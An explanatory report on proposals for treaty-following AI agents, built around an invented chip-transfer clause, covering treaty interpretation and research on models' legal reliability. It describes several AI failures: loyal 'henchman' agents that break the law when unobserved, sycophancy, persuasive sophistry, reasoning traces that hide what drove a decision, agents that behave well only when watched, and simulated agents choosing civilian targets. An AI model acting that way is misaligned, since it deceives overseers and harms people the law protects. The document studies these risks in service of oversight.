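# Technical barriers to treaty-following AI agents: legal performance, bias, sophistry and obfuscation

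## What is a treaty-following AI agent, and what must it be able to do?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. No world government enforces treaties, so they survive largely because each party has some reason to believe the others will comply. A good deal of diplomacy, including inspections, reports and joint committees, is meant to provide those reasons.

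An AI agent is a system that takes instructions in ordinary language and pursues them through many steps with little supervision. A government could use one to run a ministry's logistics, sort intelligence or probe a foreign network, and any of those jobs can conflict with the state's commitments. In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose that states build what they call treaty-following agents, which carry out their government's orders except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. The treaty text an agent follows, together with any supporting institutions, is an AI-guiding treaty. The government is the agent's principal, the legal term for the person or body an agent acts for.

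The proposal mainly concerns AI agents deployed by states, not private companies. Each agent follows one agreed treaty rather than all of international law, much of which is customary (unwritten rules formed by the general practice of states that is accepted as law). The agent interprets the treaty only to govern its own conduct, so its interpretation does not bind courts or other states. The treaty is a limit built into the agent, like a speed governor in a lorry, and the agent does not become a party to it. Maas and Olasunkanmi treat this modest version as a test case, because if agents cannot follow a single treaty written with them in mind, they are unlikely to be able to follow the rest of international law.

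Most current agents are built around a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. After this initial training, developers adjust the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and training shifts it towards the kind of answer they prefer, which is usually but not always a true one. Many recent models also write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. This lets a model note an uncertainty, or try an approach and abandon it, and has greatly improved results on problems with many steps. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to tools such as web search and let it repeatedly plan, act and look at the results.

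### The parent proposal

The idea of treaty-following AI grew out of a proposal about domestic law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI agents in high-stakes work, especially in government, should refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out legal ones. Earlier scholars had mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into computer code, and doubted that anyone could translate a phrase like "reasonable care". Language models changed that debate because they can work with statutes as written.

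The opposite of a law-following agent is called an "AI henchman". It is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when a violation would probably be discovered and harm its principal's finances or reputation. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical from a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders a special forces team to assassinate a political rival. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse, and the threat of prosecution gives them a reason to do so. That threat would not deter an AI agent trained only for loyalty. Suing or prosecuting someone afterwards is a weak substitute for an agent that refuses, because immunity doctrines shield much of what governments do.

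The parent proposal does not demand perfect obedience to every law, and it leaves open which laws an agent must follow and how much legal risk it may run. But it does ask legislators to place legal duties directly on AI agents, which would be quite new. Maas and Olasunkanmi drop that part and would instead have international law attribute an agent's conduct to the state that deploys it.

That choice weakens the complaint that duties for machines would draw attention away from the companies that build them. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) records this as a recurring worry at an August 2025 meeting in Cambridge, where more than forty scholars examined law-following AI. Two other worries apply to treaties almost unchanged. First, people resent perfect enforcement even of rules they approve of, such as traffic laws, and software that never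 breaks the rules comes close to perfect enforcement. Second, somebody has to decide whether the agent should interpret rules by their wording or by their purpose. For treaties, at least, states already have a shared answer to that question, though not a very exact one.

### Why a state would tie its own agent's hands

A hypothetical treaty obliges each party to transfer 5% of its "net computing capacity" to a shared pool every quarter, but its drafters did not define "net". One state owns 100,000 AI chips and holds 20,000 of them in reserve. It puts an AI agent in charge of the transfers and orders it to keep them low. The state owes 5,000 chips if reserve chips count towards capacity and 4,000 if they do not.

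If only 4,000 chips arrive, the other parties cannot tell whether the government ordered its agent to deliver too few, whether the agent did so on its own because that served the government, or whether someone honestly read the treaty as requiring the lower figure. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect outsiders to assume the worst. A government that intends to keep its word therefore has trouble proving it, and this gets harder as it hands more of its business to agents.

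Inspection is the obvious remedy, but to show what its agents are doing, a state may have to reveal what its military and intelligence services are doing. This trade-off between transparency and security has caused arms control agreements to fail before. Promises to share the benefits of AI have a further weakness, because the state that makes them may pull so far ahead that nobody can enforce them.

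Human officials also break treaties. The argument is that loyal but lawless agents would make breaches more likely, because they have no conscience, no career to protect and no inclination to talk to journalists. There is some experimental support for this worry. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite studies in which people who delegated a task to a machine found ways to get it to cheat without explicitly telling it to, and in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. Those experiments did not involve treaties or states, so they are evidence of the tendency but don't show how strong it would be in a foreign ministry.

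A treaty-following agent would let a government say that its agent will refuse an order to cheat, including an order from the next government. This is a stronger assurance than saying it has told its people to comply. Inspectors could then concentrate on the agent and spend less time on the activities it is involved in. The problem of trust would mostly shift to the agent, because the other parties would need to know that the agent they examined is the one in use and that nobody has altered it since. The proposal relies on this being easier to check than a state's intentions, which it may not be. Reputation and the threat of retaliation would remain in either case, and the argument for these agents is not that treaties are impossible without them.

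### The decision loop

*Treaty-Following AI* sketches one way to build such an agent with existing technology. The agent works through a legal analysis in its reasoning trace before it accepts a goal or takes a step.

The first step in the loop is noticing that an order raises a treaty issue. An order to "keep transfers low" does not mention a treaty, and many lawful orders are worded similarly. The agent has to connect the order with the quarterly obligation before the later steps can help.

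It then finds the provision that its plan might breach, here the 5% clause, and works out what the clause could plausibly mean. Capacity could either include the reserve or exclude it.

Next, the agent ranks the readings by how well the law supports each. If the text alone doesn't settle the question, the agent may look to other rules of international law or to the rulings of any tribunal the treaty has set up.

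After that comes a comparison of risks. The agent estimates how likely its planned conduct is to be a breach, and checks the estimate against a level of "acceptable legal risk" that the treaty or a tribunal has fixed. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe this in words, but the simplest arithmetic for the invented case is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability that reserve chips count, and assume that the two readings are the only candidates. Then:

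- a transfer of 5,000 or more carries no risk of breach;
- a transfer of at least 4,000 but fewer than 5,000 carries a risk of *p*;
- a transfer of fewer than 4,000 is certainly a breach.

Compromising at 4,500 therefore has no advantage, since it carries the same risk as 4,000 and requires 500 more chips. If the agent estimates *p* at 70% and the accepted risk is 10%, it must reject 4,000.

Finally, the agent acts or refuses. If it refuses, it can look for or suggest another way to reach the same goal. Here it would decline to send 4,000 and propose 5,000, the lowest figure that is safe under both readings.

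Whether the agent may act on a reading depends on the accepted level of risk. At 10%, it may send 4,000 only if it is at least 90% sure that reserves fall outside the clause. At 50%, it may act on whichever reading is more likely. A government lawyer often works to a looser standard than either and asks only whether a reading is defensible. Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that states will probably not want agents that ignore their interests when several readings are defensible, while a neutral judge would look for the best one. If each state's agent picks the defensible reading that suits its side, the same clause leads to a payment of 4,000 in one state and 5,000 in another. They think parties might tolerate small differences of that kind, but a gap of a fifth in every payment may not count as small.

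O'Keefe and colleagues considered how an agent could estimate *p* under domestic law. It could rely on its own judgement of the legal materials, but it might then reach a "radically unorthodox" conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which ties it to a human authority. However, many rules that bind governments never reach a court, and the prediction must exclude improper influences such as the chance of bribing the judge, which has no bearing on what the law is. With either method, the threshold protects the other parties only if the probability is reliable, because an agent that is wildly overconfident in 4,000 will easily pass the 10% test.

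A full legal analysis before every action would take more computing time than most users would pay for. The proposal suggests shortcuts, such as a quick first judgement on whether a question needs analysis, a store of earlier analyses of similar situations, or specialised agents that give legal advice to the others. People similarly consult a lawyer only when something seems wrong. For an AI agent, the shortcut makes the first judgement more important, because a treaty issue that the agent fails to notice gets no analysis.

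Maas and Olasunkanmi claim only that people can build and test the loop now, not that it is the best or most robust design. A separate dispute is whether the written trace is the reasoning that actually produces the decision.

### The rules for reading a treaty

Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already provide default rules of interpretation for ranking the possible readings of a treaty. The Convention has 116 parties. The United States signed but never ratified it, but the rules are also customary international law and so apply to every state. The State Department has accepted on various occasions that the Convention codifies existing law.

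Article 31 opens with the general rule that an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Each element helps an interpreter read the invented clause.

The *ordinary meaning* of "net" is what is left after a deduction, as in net weight or net income. From this, the agent can infer that something is subtracted from the total, but not what.

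*Context* is the rest of the treaty, including its preamble and annexes, along with agreements and instruments that the parties accepted in connection with it. If an annex uses the phrase "total capacity, including reserves", "net capacity" presumably means something smaller, and 4,000 seems the better reading.

*Object and purpose* may support the opposite reading. Suppose the preamble declares that the parties want to spread access to computing power. If reserves do not count, a state can reduce its obligation by relabelling chips, and one that called its entire stock a reserve would owe nothing. Under the principle of effectiveness, where one reading lets the treaty have its proper effects and another does not, good faith favours the first, so the principle points to 5,000 here.

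The interpreter must also take account of *later agreements and practice*. If every party has left out its reserves for three years and nobody has objected, that practice is strong evidence for 4,000. *Other relevant rules* of international law that apply between the parties also count, such as a definition of the same phrase in another treaty between the same states.

An interpreter turns to supplementary means under Article 32 only after applying Article 31. These are chiefly the *preparatory work* (the drafts and records of the negotiation) and the circumstances in which the states concluded the treaty. The interpreter may use them to confirm a reading, or to settle one when Article 31 leaves the meaning obscure or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Negotiating records can be hard to find. Some are scattered through old conference papers, and those for nearly all Council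 of Europe agreements are closed. Article 33 covers treaties that are authentic in several languages. The interpreter presumes that terms have the same meaning in each text and, if a difference remains, adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts. Parties can also agree on special meanings and rules of their own.

The rules list what an interpreter should consider but don't assign weights, so two competent lawyers can follow them faithfully and still disagree about the chips. An agent that applies the rules properly will sometimes have to report that the answer is uncertain, and its value of *p* should reflect that uncertainty.

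One could argue that an AI system cannot interpret a treaty "in good faith" because good faith is a state of mind, and an AI system has none. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that the Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, and that the objection would make the good-faith element harder to apply without disqualifying the interpreter. That seems a sufficient answer for their purposes, since the agent's reading serves only as an internal check on its own conduct, but it would not be sufficient for putting the agent on a tribunal.

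### How the decision could go wrong

Maas and Olasunkanmi name legal performance, bias, sophistry and obfuscation as outstanding challenges. All four can arise in the single decision about the chips.

**Legal performance** is the ability to get the law right consistently. An agent might overlook the annex, or it might hallucinate, which means presenting a fabricated fact, quotation or authority as real, such as an arbitral award that does not exist. It might also be brittle, giving a different answer when the input changes in a way that should not matter. For example, it might arrive at 5,000 when told to "keep transfers low" and 4,000 when told to "hold transfers down". A different failure is to analyze the law correctly but not act on the analysis, as when an agent concludes that the state owes 5,000 chips and then ships 4,000. Reading a treaty correctly and obeying that reading are separate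 abilities, and a high score on a law exam is evidence only of the first.

**Bias** is a systematic tendency to favour some persons, states, languages or sources in legal answers without legal justification. If the model's training text contains far more commentary from states rich in chips than from states without them, the agent may treat the exclusion of reserves as the natural reading, whoever asks. Sycophancy is the related tendency to say what the user believes or prefers, so the answer changes with the user. For example, the agent answers 4,000 for the state that contributes to the pool and 5,000 for a state that draws on it. Testers can look for sycophancy by giving the same agent the same clause and facts, but with a user who represents the other side.

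**Sophistry** is argument that persuades without being correct, whether or not the system intends to mislead. For example, the agent might write twenty polished pages, with genuine citations, showing that "net" excludes reserves in accounting, banking and energy regulation. This would be irrelevant if the treaty's own annex says otherwise, but a tired official might still approve it. Training on human feedback can make this problem worse, since it rewards answers that convince the people who rate them.

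**Obfuscation** is reasoning that is hidden or unreadable, so that the stated reasons conceal what drove the decision. Suppose the trace weighs text, context and purpose and settles on 4,000, but the order to keep transfers low actually decided the number and the trace never mentions it. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely the stated reasons match what produced the answer, and this trace would have very little of it. A trace can also be illegible, written in a jumble of languages or private shorthand.

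These failures are hard to catch because 4,000 may be the right answer. A careful agent and a sycophantic one can then send the same number of chips with the same justification, so a single decision cannot distinguish them. The difference appears only across many cases, when the facts change and the answer should change too.

Treaty-following agents therefore need effective oversight, which Maas and Olasunkanmi list as a further challenge. Overseers may have to supervise a system that is better at treaty law than they are, and research on how to do this is called scalable oversight. An agent with enough legal skill could produce justifications whose flaws no human reviewer would detect, and a henchman that behaves well whenever it is watched would look the same as a treaty-following agent.

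O'Keefe and colleagues call today's agents brittle and unreliable in various respects, and aim their proposal at future systems that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Maas and Olasunkanmi similarly think present agents are probably too brittle, unreliable and limited for direct use with treaties. Their proposal is meant for more capable agents, which they consider very plausible in the near to medium term. Until then, they advise human lawyers and judges to work out their own arguments and not hand over interpretation to AI models.

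## How well do AI systems interpret law and treaties?

In 2025, Maas and Olasunkanmi reached their cautious verdict on the agents then available, and models have improved since. Improvement is easiest to measure in domestic law, where researchers can use exam papers, court decisions and marked answers. Only a few experiments involve international law, and most of those used models that are now one or two years old. It is therefore uncertain how well each result applies to treaties or to current models.

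### Benchmarks and law exams

LegalBench, a leading benchmark for law, is a fixed set of legal reasoning tasks with agreed answers that researchers use to compare models. According to the workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores almost twenty percentage points higher on it than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Models have improved similarly on law school exams. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, and by spring 2025 another OpenAI model, o3, had earned several A+ grades.

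Progress on LegalBench has since slowed sharply. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard dated 13 October, has Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in first place with 88.56% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in third with 88.30%. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, scores 87.03%, so the lead gained in eleven months is only about 1.5 points. Paying more doesn't help much either. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs less than a thirteenth as much as Claude Fable 5 for the same amount of text and scores only 1.6 points lower.

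The remaining questions may be hard, or their official answers may be debatable or wrong, in which case a better lawyer would not score any higher. The leaderboard doesn't show which, but when cheap and expensive models score almost the same, the test is no longer much use for choosing between them.

A score of 88.56% also means a wrong answer to roughly one question in nine. In the invented chip treaty, the agent could run a 10% risk of breach. If an agent made mistakes about treaties at the LegalBench rate and could not tell which answers were wrong, it would exceed that limit. If it knew which answers were likely to be wrong, it could refuse or ask for help in those cases, and the error rate would matter much less. The agent therefore needs good calibration, which an accuracy score does not measure. A well-calibrated agent is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence.

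O'Keefe and colleagues list several things to check before trusting any benchmark. The questions should resemble real cases, and the answers should not depend too much on the marker's taste or go out of date when the law changes. The questions should also not have appeared in the model's training text, since the model could then score well from memory. Law makes all of this harder. Legal text is abundant, but even briefs from the largest law firms frequently contain errors, and judges often leave out of their opinions some of the reasoning that led them to the result, so a model trained on those opinions learns from an incomplete record.

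Many legal tests also cover only one country's law. *NitiBench+* (2026) covers Thai law across 17 domains, and *GPBam* (2026) consists of exam questions in German public law. Skill at domestic law probably transfers to treaties to some extent, and Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that this may help explain why models do well on international questions at all. But this transfer can also introduce errors. American courts have sometimes weighed the elements of treaty interpretation differently than the Vienna Convention requires. A model trained on many American judgments could learn the American approach and lose no marks for it on an American law exam.

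Exams also don't test the first step in the decision loop, which is noticing that there is a legal issue at all. A student knows that an exam question contains legal issues to find, but an agent ordered to "keep transfers low" has no such warning. An A+ is good evidence that a model can analyze an issue once it is looking for one, but much weaker evidence that it would notice the issue in the middle of a logistics job.

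### Arguing one side

The best-known experiment in international law used the Philip C. Jessup competition, a moot court in which student teams argue a fictional dispute between two states and submit written pleadings, called memorials, for judges to mark. The International Law Students Association, which runs the competition, describes the experiment in *Upcoming Webinar* (2025). In 2024 the organisers asked two researchers, Damien Charlotin and Niccolò Ridi, to generate ten complete memorials with Google's Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Judges in the 2025 competition marked these memorials without knowing what had written them.

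The AI memorials earned average to superior scores, and a few came close to full marks. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that the judges found the memorials clear and well organised but weak in substantive analysis.

This is better evidence than most legal benchmarks provide, because real Jessup judges marked full pieces of legal work and could not favour or penalise AI work. However, the sample was only ten memorials. The models are also about two years old, and newer ones are probably less weak in analysis, given that AI exam grades have risen since 2022.

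The bigger problem is that a memorial is advocacy. It earns a high mark by making the strongest case for one state, while a treaty-following agent has to estimate how likely it is that the other state is right. In the chip example, a model could write equally excellent memorials for 4,000 chips and for 5,000 without being able to tell which should win. A student can manage without that judgment, but the agent needs it to set its value of *p*.

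Weak analysis is also harder for supervising officials to catch when it is clearly written, because a well-organised argument makes reviewers less wary.

### Deciding a case

Judging is closer to what a treaty-following agent does. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) of the University of Chicago Law School gave GPT-4o an appeal to decide and compared it with 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. They were repeating an experiment designed by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The appeal came from a real war crimes case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically and made the lower court's decision either consistent or inconsistent with precedent, which produced four versions of the case. If a judge's decision changes when only the portrayal of the defendant changes, something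 other than the law has influenced it.

GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetically a party was portrayed. The law students did much the same, while the professional judges were influenced by sympathy. Tech.co's *Study*, a press report on the experiment, puts adherence to precedent at over 90% for GPT-4o and 85% for the students.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, describes some of the attempts. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to take sympathy into account. Its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary concludes that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but the failed prompts don't establish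 that, because more training might still change the model's behavior.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on a public lecture in April 2026 in which Posner described a further experiment. It used a complicated "choice of law" problem, in which a court must decide which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes. The account doesn't name the models or give the number of trials, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence for complete consistency is.

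Posner doesn't see this as clearly favoring AI. Law students are formalists too, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. He thinks judging also takes experience and a sense of context, and that a model trained on published opinions learns only the official account of how judges decide.

The objection that formalism is a defect in a judge is much weaker for a treaty-following agent. The other parties to a treaty want the agent to apply the text and ignore irrelevant appeals, rather than use flexible judgment about its own government's obligations. GPT-4o did roughly what they would want, so its formalism may be an advantage here.

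This result is limited evidence of how well models would interpret treaties. Sympathy for a defendant is a mild kind of pressure, and a model that resists it may still give way when its own principal wants a particular answer. The experiment also rewarded one specific kind of formalism, following precedent. A new treaty has no precedents, and rulings of the International Court of Justice formally bind only the states in the case. Article 31 requires the interpreter to consider a treaty's object and purpose, so a strict formalist who relied only on a dictionary definition of "net" would be misapplying the rule. The appeal did not test whether a model can follow a rule that requires looking beyond the words.

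### Ordinary meaning

The general rule of interpretation begins with ordinary meaning, and language models seem well suited to finding it because they are trained on far more ordinary language than any lexicographer has read. *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2023) made an early case for using them to interpret contracts. One of its examples is the litigation after Hurricane Katrina, in which insurers and policyholders disputed whether "flood" covered water from levees that had failed through human negligence. A federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises, and decided that it did.

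Arbel and Hoffman turned phrases into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent how a model places a phrase in relation to others. Phrases with similar uses get similar lists. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, they measured the gap with the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, and grows as they diverge. A flood caused by rainfall or a storm was fairly close to the policy's flood clause, and a flood caused by joy was further away, as it should be. The distance seemed to depend more on how typical the cause was than on whether people were to blame for it, which the authors took as support for the court. They also warned that such measurements are fragile, and used ten different models to make them more reliable. The method doesn't set a threshold for how close a flood must be to fall under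 the clause.

Judges have begun to try similar things. In his lecture, Posner mentioned a federal appellate judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers to questions of legal interpretation with people's answers to similar questions. The two sets of answers correlated moderately at best, which the paper describes as too weak for decisions with these stakes. Training on a vast amount of text apparently does not guarantee that a model understands a phrase the way most readers do.

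Language models can match human judgments more closely on other legal questions. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study of negligence, which turns on whether somebody took reasonable care. Most legal scholars think the answer should depend on what a precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. Jurors give much more weight to whether other people usually take the precaution, and the language models' judgments followed the same pattern. In other studies, models matched human judgments in some cases but not others, sometimes depending on the model.

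The average person may not be the right benchmark for interpreting treaties. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that the ordinary meaning of a treaty term depends on its context and the parties' later agreements and practice, as well as on everyday use. Correlating only moderately with survey respondents is therefore a less serious flaw in a treaty agent than in a model that interprets home insurance. A better test would compare the agent's interpretations with those of treaty lawyers from several states, including states with opposing interests in the clause.

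### The law of armed conflict

Some tests relate more closely to the treaties that governments worry about most. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) ran 90 simulations of an international crisis, set in three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 acted as agents over many turns and chose targets. It measured how often each model selected civilian targets, how often it selected dual-use targets (which serve both civilian and military purposes), and the average and maximum civilian casualties it would accept.

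The rule of distinction, one of the most basic in the law of armed conflict, allows a force to attack military objects but not civilian ones. All three models broke this rule, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%.

That is a bad result, and it comes from a setting that exams leave out, where a model is working on a task and the law is in the background. But these were off-the-shelf models, not designed to follow a particular treaty, so the rates are better read as a baseline for ordinary agents than as a measure of what a treaty-following agent would do. The rates also don't show why the models chose civilian targets. A model that misreads the law and classifies a power station as a lawful target would need a different fix from one that correctly classifies it as unlawful and attacks anyway.

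Researchers have started to build more tests in this area. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests models in extreme military scenarios for blind spots about international law, and *ARMOR 2025* (2026) evaluates their safety in military rather than civilian contexts. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) pilots a benchmark for human rights. Few tests cover treaty interpretation in the strict sense, where a model must apply Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to a disputed clause. Published results on this task for the newest models are hard to find, though some may exist.

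*Treaty-Following AI* cites some less formal evidence from experiments in which international lawyers asked publicly available chatbots about treaty and customary law. Some of these chatbots were not the best available at the time, but experienced scholars and judges often found the answers coherent and convincing. Maas and Olasunkanmi add "at least on their face". This caution is sensible because a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether the model reached it by the proper method.

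### Invented authorities

Hallucinated citations were an early and very public failure of legal AI. In the summer of 2023, Arbel and Hoffman described ChatGPT as best known for leading lawyers to submit fake authorities. They cited *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case from that June, and a Texas appeal in which the court suspected that counsel had used ChatGPT and made up cases. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner said in his April 2026 lecture that courts were receiving more and more filings with fabricated citations and responding with sanctions.

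A language model generates text that is likely to come next, and the basic process doesn't include looking up the cases it cites. It can invent a case because a made-up name with a plausible court and year can be just as likely as a real one.

The standard remedy for hallucinations is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a database of real documents and has the model answer from the relevant ones. This helps, but Maas and Olasunkanmi note that hallucinations have persisted even in the products of legal research companies that use it. The search may return the wrong document, or the model may credit the right one with a holding it does not contain. A false holding is in some ways worse than an invented case, because someone has to read the case to catch the error, while a clerk can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist.

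A treaty-following agent works mainly from one designated text, so a simple program could check every quotation from it against the official version. Arbitral awards, committee resolutions and foreign ministry statements are harder to check because they are published in many different places.

Counting hallucinations also leaves many errors undetected. O'Keefe and colleagues describe richer measures, such as whether an answer deals with every aspect of the question. In the chip case, an agent that accurately cited five real authorities would have a hallucination rate of zero even if it overlooked the annex that decides the matter.

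### Loopholes and unfamiliar problems

A legal zero-day is a hidden weakness in a body of law that someone could exploit. It is the equivalent of a zero-day in computer security, a flaw that attackers can use before the people responsible for the software know about it. The chip treaty may have a legal zero-day, since a state that relabels its whole stock as a reserve might owe nothing. *Treaty-Following AI* cites a study that tested models on legal puzzles and found that they could not yet find such flaws reliably.

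An agent that cannot spot a loophole can't exploit it for its government, but it also can't warn the parties about it, so whether this limitation is good depends on what the agent is for. A treaty that is safe only because agents miss its flaws will become less safe as models improve. The study is at least a year old, so some of that protection may already be gone.

A related weakness appears in new situations. In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), models from six families drafted constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of forty sessions, a single model played six or seven characters, such as an idealist and a pragmatist, who debated and voted. Most of the 627 resulting clauses adapted an idea from human law to machines. The privacy of the home, for example, became a private memory space to which only the agent held the key. But the models did not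 work through what the new situation would change. They mentioned self-modification several times, but treated it as a version of human learning and did not explore it further.

Drafting a constitution is a different task from interpreting a treaty, and the six model families did not include Claude or OpenAI's flagship models. Still, a treaty on AI will have to apply to technology that its drafters never saw. Suppose a state replaces half its chips with a new kind of processor that does the same work differently. An agent that reasons by resemblance will check whether the new device looks like a chip, when a good interpreter would ask what the 5% was supposed to share and whether counting devices still achieves that.

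### The material behind the text

Treaty length is no longer much of an obstacle. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that the longest context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) have grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023. An agent can keep a long treaty and all its annexes in its context while it works.

However, the Vienna Convention rules require interpreters to consider more than the treaty itself, and tests on domestic law rarely measure whether AI systems can do this. An agent must know about agreements the parties made after its training ended, so it needs frequent retraining or a regularly updated database. It must also know which other rules of international law apply between the parties. For example, a definition of "capacity" in another treaty is relevant if both states have joined that treaty, but may be of little use if only one has.

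Evidence of state practice is probably the hardest to get. To use practice in the chip case, the agent would have to find out what each party transferred every quarter, how each counted its reserves, and whether anyone objected. It would then have to decide whether silence meant that the others agreed or that they hadn't noticed. Maas and Olasunkanmi think such fact-finding could be difficult or unworkably slow for agents whose natural skills lie in using a computer. Where negotiating records are closed, as with the Council of Europe agreements, the agent cannot consult them.

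These are limits of access, and more intelligence will not remove them. Testing an agent with and without a complete file distinguishes them from limits of reasoning. If it gets the clause wrong only when the file is incomplete, the problem is access, but if it still gets the clause wrong with the complete file, its reasoning is at fault. Exams supply the facts, as did the war crimes appeal, so good results on either are evidence about reasoning only. Better reasoning can still lead an agent to recognise that its file is incomplete and lower its confidence accordingly.

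Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that human lawyers face the same gaps, because they can't read closed archives either. They also suggest, a little cynically, that judges and scholars don't always do thorough empirical work on state practice. For future treaties, the parties could agree to keep an authoritative digital record. The comparison with human lawyers is a convincing argument against holding machines to a standard that no human meets.

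Missing documents may be a bigger problem when both sides use agents. A government lawyer who lacks a document can call a colleague who was at the negotiations, ask the other side, or wait. An agent handling routine transfers may have to act on what it has. The two sides' agents may also be missing different documents, because each government keeps its own notes of the talks. Suppose one agent has a memo suggesting that the negotiators meant to count reserves, and estimates the probability *p* that reserves count at 70%. Another agent of equal skill, without the memo, estimates it at 5%. If the accepted risk is 10%, the first state's agent must count the reserves and send its full 5%, while the second state's agent may leave them out.

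## Does an agent reach the same answer every time, and act on it?

Two agents with different files can disagree about the chip clause without either reasoning badly. It is more worrying when one agent gives different answers from the same file. If it concludes on Monday that the state owes 5,000 chips and on Tuesday that the state owes 4,000, its government can't tell the other parties what the agent will do. An agent that concludes 5,000 every time may still ship 4,000 when an official asks it to. Researchers have tested for both faults, though mostly in domestic law and in separate experiments.

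### Asking the same question twice

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. They used OpenAI's o1 to summarise the facts and the strongest arguments for each side in five paragraphs, and to rename the parties so that a model could not simply recall the outcome. They asked three other models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times with identical wording. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. On a sample of 50 questions, o1 named different winners on 28%.

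The researchers had tried to prevent this variation in the three main models by setting the temperature to zero. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At zero it should always pick the likeliest word, so the same question should always get the same answer. But computers round their numbers, and the order in which a server adds them up can depend on how many other requests it is handling. If two words are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the analysis may then change too.

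A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the experiment and found no unsound analysis in them. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. In a free speech case, for example, they sometimes concluded that a restriction on business went further than necessary and sometimes that it didn't. Judges had split on these cases too, so some of the inconsistency reflects real uncertainty in the law.

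An agent could use the variation in its answers to estimate probabilities. If it finds in 14 of 20 runs that reserve chips count, it might set *p* at 70%. But the spread of a model's answers may have little to do with its chance of being right. Claude 3.5 answered consistently on almost 90% of the questions, yet it agreed with the actual court only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

An agent that gives inconsistent answers is also easy to exploit. Suppose it clears a transfer of 4,000 chips in 30% of runs. A ministry that runs it five times has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one clearance, and can then keep that run and delete the others.

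Even the newest models sometimes change their answers when given the same request again. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 requests to seven models, each through two commercial services, five times on each of two days. Each request asked whether the public documents for a blood glucose meter met a requirement. Through their makers' own services, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests within the first day and GPT-6 Astra on 6. On one request, Opus 5.5 answered "satisfied" in one run and "not satisfied" in the next, and could not decide in the other three. The passages it cited changed more often than its verdicts, on 23 requests.

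These figures don't show whether models have become steadier since 2025, because the questions are different and most of the services now reject or ignore a temperature of zero. Suzuki also works for a company that has built its own reproducible system, but that system is good evidence about the cause of the variation. With server software that makes the arithmetic independent of other traffic, all 350 outputs of an open model under load exactly matched its earlier ones. Without it, the text varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the verdict on 5. The fix made the run 18% slower, which a government could easily accept, but it guarantees the same answer only when the request is worded identically.

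### Changing the words

Officials will not use exactly the same words to ask an agent the same question. *Prompting from the bench* tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, each worded in nine ways. Some changes were tiny, such as "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Other wordings asked whether the customer was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two options was right. The verdict stayed the same across all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

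That figure makes the models look slightly worse than they were, because one of the wordings asks whether you disagree that John is not covered, which confuses people too. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous on only 33% of items. Three small models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes in the plainest wording. A much larger model, Llama 70B, shifted by more than 40 percentage points depending on whether the statement it was asked about said "covered" or "not covered".

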